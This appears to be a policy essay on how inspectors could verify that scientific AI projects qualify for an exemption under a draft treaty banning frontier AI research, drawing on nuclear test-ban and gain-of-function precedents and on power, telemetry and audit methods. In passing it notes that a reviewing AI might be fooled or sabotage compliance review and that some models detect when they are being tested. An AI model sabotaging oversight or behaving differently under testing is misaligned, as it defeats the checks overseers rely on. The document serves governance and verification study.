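India had refused to join the treaty, so neither the treaty's prohibition nor Article V applied when it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert in May 1974. India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied on the understanding that India would use it only for peaceful purposes, and India maintained that it had done so. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Supplier countries tightened their nuclear export rules in response. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, said publicly that the device had been a bomb,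 and India openly tested weapons the following year.

By the time governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, most had given up on separating peaceful nuclear explosions from weapon tests. Article I forbids any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion". A device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and weapon designers can learn much of what they would from a weapon test by measuring a peaceful explosion. China wanted to keep the peaceful option. The compromise allows a later conference to consider peaceful explosions, but only if every member present agrees and only through an amendment that rules out any military benefit. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it.

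If an AI method works equally well on science and on general AI, a scientific purpose would be as poor a safeguard as a peaceful purpose was for nuclear explosions like India's test.

The comparison is misleading for most scientific models. A nuclear device for digging canals is already a bomb, but GraphCast, a weather model, isn't even a weak superintelligence. Banning peaceful explosions also sacrificed little, because engineers had cheaper alternatives by then. Banning every scientific model would sacrifice far more, so a drafter has much more reason to look for a workable distinction.

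The test-ban treaty also forbids an event rather than a field of knowledge. American weapon designers stopped testing in 1992 and have since studied their warheads with supercomputer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In this respect, the treaty is closer to the MIRI draft's ceiling on training compute than to its ban on research. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and a large training run at least needs a lot of chips and electricity.

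Article V does offer one idea that could work for AI, which resembles keeping a model on its developer's servers and sending scientists only the results. It would have the same drawback, because biologists who need to adapt the model themselves would be unable to.

### The pause on virus research

Restrictions on gain-of-function research are the closest match for a ban on AI research, because they restrict experiments and not just finished products. Broadly, gain of function means changing an organism to give it a new trait or strengthen an existing one, which biologists do routinely. The controversy is about experiments that make dangerous germs more dangerous.

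In 2011, laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended some of this work in 2012. In 2014, federal laboratories had several accidents with dangerous germs. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made officials doubt whether even the best laboratories were safe enough.

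In October 2014, the U.S. government stopped giving new money to projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Researchers could still test natural strains unless they expected the tests to strengthen the virus. The head of a funding agency could also make an exception for work "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

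The National Institutes of Health first identified 18 projects that might be affected. Contract work had to stop, while scientists with existing grants were asked to pause voluntarily. The U.S. government wrote in a November 2014 FAQ that the pause was not meant to affect flu surveillance in general. But Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told the government's biosecurity advisers that her stop-work order included projects that tracked circulating flu viruses, according to the public radio station WFDD.

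The definition caused trouble for MERS research too. Discover magazine explained that the natural virus doesn't infect small laboratory animals well enough to study the disease in them, so researchers have to adapt it. They use the adapted viruses to develop drugs and test vaccines. But a virus that makes mice sicker is more harmful in a mammal, so the definition seemed to cover this work even if the adaptation made the virus no more dangerous to people.

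The pause eventually covered 21 projects. NIH later funded 10 of them through exceptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Five of the ten dealt with flu and five with MERS, according to Infowarrior's *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a news report reposted to a mailing list. Releasing nearly half the projects suggests that the original rule was too broad, but it could also mean that officials granted exceptions too freely. The counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

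The government had planned to finish its review in less than a year. The pause lasted more than three.

### From a pause to a review

By 2016 the government's advisers had a better definition. *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft by a working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, concluded that only a small subset of the work needed extra oversight, namely experiments that could produce a germ both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. A virus adapted to mice would no longer count merely because it harmed mice. An appendix gave example studies on each side of the line, which would have helped scientists interpret their letters in 2014. The draft also accepted that some studies should not go ahead at all, because their benefits couldn't justify the risk.

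The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause that December. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services would now review proposals for research expected to create enhanced germs that might cause a pandemic. Scientists had to persuade the panel that the expected benefits justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

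ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the official record kept by the department's emergency-preparedness agency, lists only four proposals that reached the panel. The panel approved two flu projects with changes. Both had passed scientific review in 2013, lost their gain-of-function funding in the pause and got it back only in 2019. The panel rejected the risky parts of the other two, which it received in 2019 and 2024. NIH still funded the rest of the 2019 project, so the reviewers could remove a dangerous experiment without ending the research around it.

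The funding agency decided which projects to refer, and an agency that has already judged a project scientifically worthwhile has some reason not to send it for another review. Four cases in about seven years might mean that the narrower definition worked, but it might also mean that the agency did not refer some projects it should have.

Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch found a subtler weakness in the requirement that no safer method exist. He argued in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty whether a particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets. A scientist can therefore satisfy the rule by choosing such a question. A narrow chemistry model may be enough to find which molecules dissolve best, but an AI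 laboratory could justify a general-purpose model by asking instead whether one system can plan and run an entire chemistry programme, which by definition requires such a model.

The rules have since become much stricter. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. The White House released the policy in July 2026, according to NIH's *White House Releases New U.S. Government Policy* (2026). It bans federal support for such research and adds review and reporting requirements for all life sciences research. Review now covers much more research than the 2014 pause, which applied to three kinds of virus, or the 2016 advisers' proposal, which focused on a small subset of experiments.

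A ban on AI research could define restricted work as the advisers did, by the dangerous thing it might produce, with worked examples for scientists to compare against. Its drafters should probably also assume that a temporary pause will last several times as long as planned, which could leave a weather group waiting three years over a new architecture that turns out to be harmless.

Controlling funding would be much less effective for AI. The 2014 pause applied only to federal funding, and Lipsitch wanted to extend it to private research. Companies produced most of the language-model methods on Barnett's list, so a similar pause on AI would stop university scientists but not most developers of general AI.

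The 2014 rule also had a physical boundary that AI research lacks. It exempted computer modelling and work on isolated virus genes, because neither produces a virus that can infect anyone. In AI research, a ban would often restrict the computer experiment itself.

Ideas spread in biology too. Both ferret studies appeared in leading journals in 2012, and people could still read them after any later pause on funding. But repeating the work requires the virus, the animals, the skill and a secure laboratory, whereas using a published method for training a model better may require only a few lines of code and some rented chips.

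## How could inspectors check a claim to the exemption?

Suppose a university hospital wants to build a model that designs antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise germs. The group plans to train it on public protein structures, antibody sequences from 3,000 patients, and a drug company's unpublished measurements of how tightly antibodies bind. Training will take about 5 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 23 days on 64 H100s, so under the MIRI draft agreement the group needs approval and must use monitored chips. A member of the group has also invented an attention layer that skips most of the comparisons between amino acids. The layer saves a lot of compute on long proteins and might do the same on long documents, but nobody has tried it on those.

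Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify a research ban covers most of what an inspector could do to check a group's claim that its work is exempt. He leaves open which research a ban should restrict, so inspectors could use his methods with almost any legal test. Eight of the methods, such as sting operations, concern secret projects and matter less for a group that has applied openly for the exemption. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of the treaty, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described his list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach".

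### The research plan

Scher suggests that high-risk organisations and researchers register their plans with the authorities before they start. An organisation counts as high-risk if it is relatively likely to do important restricted research, for instance because its lawful work is similar to that research or because it has the relevant expertise. The antibody group might qualify because of its new layer, or because it has hired someone from OpenAI.

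At this point the inspector has only a document describing what the model will output, what data the group will use and how large the run will be. If the description is honest, she can use it to settle several of the legal tests, but she can't tell from it whether the layer would improve a language model. Scher concedes that predicting the later effects of research is inherently difficult.

He expects registration mainly to prevent accidents. It also makes blame easier to assign. If a registered project turns out to be restricted research, either the authorities misclassified it or the researchers departed from their plan. A scientist who described the work accurately would have a good defence, provided the law recognised it.

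Article IX of the draft would also let officials interview researchers who work near the restricted areas and track where they are employed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Monitoring the companies' staff would barely affect scientific research, but the conference attendees must include many people who work on proteins, weather and materials, since they present their methods there.

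### Code and training data

Before training starts, the group has to hand over its code and data. Scher would have an AI system read the code, the experiment logs and the research documents, and show human inspectors only the findings that bear on compliance. His example is a finding that some code "implements a novel training algorithm" and is therefore restricted research. A similar finding about the antibody group's layer could stop the project.

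For training on monitored chips, though, Scher describes a less strict check, in which every algorithm must be either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The whitelist in the MIRI draft has no exception for irrelevant algorithms, so any new layer would fail. Chemists who build a new rotational symmetry into a model of atomic forces should pass Scher's check easily. The antibody group would have a harder time, because a layer like theirs might also let language models skip comparisons that they now spend compute on.

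Scher worries that outsiders might not be able to confirm that the review covered all the code every time, and that the reviewing AI might be fooled or might sabotage the process. Scientific projects add another problem, because the reviewer has to understand both the science and AI well to judge whether, for example, an antibody method is relevant to frontier AI. An AI system that could do this reliably might also be able to do restricted research, and Scher elsewhere proposes keeping such systems off the chips.

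The training data is probably the best evidence that the project is what the group says it is. An inspector can open the files and check that they contain amino-acid sequences and atomic coordinates instead of essays and computer programs. One rule that Scher mentions would limit code to 5% of the training tokens, and the antibody model's data would contain none. Proving that the group trained only on these files is harder. Researchers have proposed techniques for this, but Scher says they are not ready to use.

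Scher suggests that an agreement might limit AI-generated training data, but a general limit could stop protein researchers from training a model on its own predictions, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2. He also suggests a rule about which subjects the data may cover, which would be much easier for the antibody group to meet.

### What power use reveals

Once training begins, Article VII lets inspectors monitor the chips through cameras, visits, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the technical body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off. The antibody group therefore has a strong interest in whether inspectors can use these measurements to distinguish its model from a language model.

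In each training step, a forward pass computes an output, a backward pass works out how to change the model's parameters, and an optimiser update changes them. Ordinary use, called inference, needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of its current. The optimiser update stood out most, because the chip spends that phase largely waiting for memory and draws a quieter current. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been 55% accurate.

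All 17 of their models were language models, and the non-AI cases were an idle chip and small test programs for tasks such as sorting numbers and multiplying matrices. They didn't test a protein or weather model, but developers train those with the same three phases, so the classifier would probably label them correctly as training. An inspector couldn't use that label to determine what kind of model the group is training.

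Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a wider range of computing work. They took readings once a second from sensors built into nine types of Nvidia chip, over 1,404 runs. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. The non-training runs included 65 scientific computing runs, such as simulations of bodies moving under gravity. The training runs included both image and language models, but the main classifier used one label for all training.

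It also mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. If an inspector treated every half-minute stretch as a separate test, a chip that spent all day on a climate simulation would set off about 88 false alarms. Real errors probably cluster, with most simulations causing none and a few causing them constantly, which would be worse for the scientists running those few. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) faces a similar problem when it looks for training in a data centre's total power draw, because other loads can resemble training.

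### Can a meter tell proteins from text?

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing this in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They collected 3,430 labelled jobs from a research computer at MIT, covering 26 versions of ten kinds of neural network, including the language model BERT and two models that predict the properties of molecules, SchNet and DimeNet. Their best classifier identified the right version 93% of the time from a minute of readings on each chip's activity, memory, temperature and power. The best result was about 83% when the readings came from the first minute of a job, perhaps because loading data looks much the same for every model.

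Only 131 of the jobs, under 4% of the total, used SchNet, DimeNet or the other two networks of their type, so a classifier could get nearly all of them wrong and still score well. Tang and colleagues don't report which models their classifier confused. They also tested it only on models it had learned to recognise, whereas a new scientific architecture wouldn't match anything in the inspector's library.

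*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites 95% accuracy across ten architectures on data from the same computer, and similar accuracy for other scientific computing, in some cases from power draw alone. It treats these results as a reason to think that cloud companies could check customers' claims about what they are running.

These methods detect the structure of a calculation. *Energon* (2025) used traces of power and heat to identify a transformer's family and even its number of attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that work in parallel). If two models have the same structure, the subject of their data makes little difference to the chip, which multiplies matrices of numbers either way. Meta's protein model ESM-2, for example, learns to fill in hidden amino acids with much the same kind of transformer that BERT uses to fill in hidden words. An inspector with a good meter might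 recognise GraphCast, because its network is built around a map of the globe, but would be very unlikely to tell ESM-2 from a language model of the same size.

Network traffic could reveal the model's size. In a common arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and works on different examples, and after every step the chips exchange one number for each parameter. At 16 bits per number, that is about 190 megabytes for a model the size of AlphaFold 2 and 48 gigabytes for a language model with 24 billion parameters. An inspector could easily tell these two apart, but Evo 2, the genome model, has 40 billion parameters and would look like a large language model by this measure.

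Article VII would also let the technical body slow the connections between chips, so that a facility could run existing models but not train large new ones. The antibody group couldn't train efficiently in such a facility either.

The article also allows limits on numerical precision to separate AI from other work. Many physics simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. A climate centre could therefore continue its work under a restriction to 64-bit arithmetic, while anyone training a large language model there would find it impractically slow. This might greatly reduce the need to inspect supercomputers. It wouldn't separate scientific machine learning from general AI, because many scientific models also train in 16-bit arithmetic.

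### Comparing the run with the declaration

An inspector could instead check whether the chips are doing the work the group declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's current during permitted work, then used a monitor to flag later readings that didn't match. The monitor wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second windows when the chip was generating text and 0.1% when it was idle. Requiring three flags in five successive windows before raising an alarm reduced false alarms to one in 8.8 hours of declared work.

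At that rate, separate monitors on 64 chips would raise about 175 false alarms a day. The estimate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate might be very different, but inspectors would need a quick way to dismiss them.

In Kimpson's experiment, training was the prohibited activity. The antibody group is allowed to train, so the inspector would have to record its approved run and look for departures from it, which Kimpson didn't test. The results also suggest trouble for research groups that change their plans. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. Kimpson regards this as a fairly safe way to fail, because the inspector notices at once. But the antibody group could face constant alarms if it changed its model halfway through or ran a simulation it had forgotten to declare.

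Rerunning part of the work is more informative. The group saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspector starts from one copy, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next copy. She could repeat 1% of the antibody run on a single eight-chip server in under two days. A match would be good evidence that this code and these data produced the change between the two copies, which no power trace could establish. The meters would still help to check that the chips weren't doing anything else at the same time.

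### Experiments too small to find

Small experiments may escape notice. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster with less computing capacity than about eight H100s, and about half of the methods on Barnett's list needed no more than that. An inspector who has approved the antibody group's plan, code, data and training run still can't rule out that someone has tried the new layer on a small language model.

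Scher's partial answer is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Anyone who wants to use the layer in a large language model will need monitored chips, and a reviewer could then find the unfamiliar method in the code. This is a reasonable defence against large new models if inspectors know about the large clusters. It does much less to stop knowledge from building up during a long halt.

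### Testing the finished model

Scher also proposes that outsiders test models for unexplained gains in capability. If compute and methods are supposed to stay fixed, a model that does much better than expected suggests that somebody has broken a rule. He wouldn't treat such a result as proof, because researchers are poor at predicting how capable a model will be, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

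A test of general ability makes sense for a scientific language model. An inspector could give ether0 and the general model it came from the same programming problems, and would probably find that the chemistry training had made the model worse at them. The antibody model can't attempt a programming problem, so it would pass the test, but the inspector would learn nothing about its new layer.

Testing it on antibodies would be worse. AlphaFold 2's jump in accuracy would have looked like an unexplained gain, and new methods did cause it. A regulator who investigated every such jump in a scientific field would mostly be investigating the field's best work. The tests should therefore measure general abilities, and only in models that can plausibly have them.

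### Review before publication

The group now has a working model and a paper. Under Scher's proposal, high-risk researchers would submit their results to the authorities before publishing, and automated classifiers might speed up the review. The reviewer could ask the group to remove the section on the new layer. Scher also expects that people in high-risk fields would have to stop developing code in public. This would be a loss for biologists, who often improve one another's software before any paper exists.

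American law has precedents, though they are contested. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates the First Amendment. Scher calls the law ambiguous and controversial. A university could plausibly challenge an order to remove three pages from an antibody paper, and the government would find that order harder to defend than its attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb article.

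### Auditors in the laboratory

Article IX would place American and Chinese auditors in "projects difficult to distinguish from restricted research". Scher compares them to the resident inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at the hospital could attend meetings, read notebooks and ask a doctoral student why she tested the layer on such long sequences. This would reveal far more about what the group is trying to do than any of the automated checks.

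A nuclear inspector can compare the plant with its written procedures, while an auditor in the antibody group has to judge whether an unfamiliar method would help language models. Few people can do this well. If 5,000 scientific projects each needed one American and one Chinese auditor, the two governments would need 10,000 auditors, about twice Scher and colleagues' estimate of the technical staff at the top AI companies. The draft refers only to "selected" organisations, so some less labour-intensive check would have to select them.

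### What happens when most applicants are honest

Suppose officials review those 5,000 projects, of which 50 (1%) are pretexts. They flag 90% of the pretexts and 5% of the genuine projects. These numbers are invented, but an official would probably be pleased with a review that accurate.

It flags 45 pretexts and about 248 honest projects. If p is the share of projects that are pretexts, s the share of pretexts that the review flags, and f the share of honest projects that it flags, then the proportion of flags that are correct is

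p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15%.

So more than five out of six flagged groups have done nothing wrong, because so few of the projects are pretexts. If a tenth of the projects were pretexts, two-thirds of the flags would be correct, and if one in a thousand were, fewer than 2% would be.

A second review of the flagged projects helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first review's. The table assumes that the second review, like the first, flags 90% of the pretexts it receives. The fractions are averages.

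| | Pretexts flagged | Honest projects flagged | Flags that are correct | Pretexts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review only | 45 | 248 | 15% | 5 |
| Second review flags 5% of the honest projects it receives | 40.5 | 12 | 77% | 9.5 |
| Second review flags 50% of them | 40.5 | 124 | 25% | 9.5 |

The last row shows what might happen if a second official read the same plan and had the same worries. An official who shares the first one's suspicion of an unfamiliar attention layer would object to it too. The second reviewer needs different evidence to get the better result, such as a rerun of the training or an hour with the scientists. A second review also lets a few more pretexts through, so a government that feared even one of them might keep all 293 projects on hold.

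Delay matters as much as the final verdict. If every flag meant a three-month hold, honest scientists would lose about 62 years of work in total from the first review alone. If a second review took two weeks and only the projects that failed it waited the full three months, the loss would fall to about 13 years.

The calculation covers only scientific projects used as a pretext for AI research. It leaves out genuine ones like the antibody group's, which could pass both reviews and still produce a layer that turned out to be very useful for language models.

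### Costs to scientists

The hospital's patients may have agreed to let researchers use their antibody sequences, but they probably didn't agree to let foreign inspectors read them. The drug company may refuse to hand over measurements that its competitors would pay for. The MIRI draft's safeguards would deter leaks, but a patient or a company might still not want anyone outside the hospital to see the data.

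The automated review that Scher proposes for code would also work for the data. The authorities could send the hospital a program that would confirm that the files contained sequences and measurements, count any text or code, and report only the totals. The hospital would want assurance that the program sent out nothing else, and the inspectors would want assurance that it had examined the files the group actually used.

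Rahman and Tajdari argue that their sensor readings protect privacy because they don't include a model's data or parameters. This is true of readings taken once a second, and it is an advantage over opening the files. Faster measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a network's architecture and parameters from similar physical signals. A company that lets inspectors attach a fast probe is trusting them with some of its trade secrets, so it would be sensible to delete the raw recordings after the check.

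Scher thinks automation could make reviews of research plans much faster than those by the ethics boards and drug regulators scientists already deal with. It probably could for a weather model with a familiar design. Projects with new methods would take longest, because a person would have to look at them.

Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or for political repression, and that even well-meaning officials could damage research that the ban permits. Some of his methods carry much less of this risk. A protected channel for whistleblowers, for example, places almost no burden on the antibody group, and a colleague who has watched the work for a year may notice a pretext that every automated check has missed.
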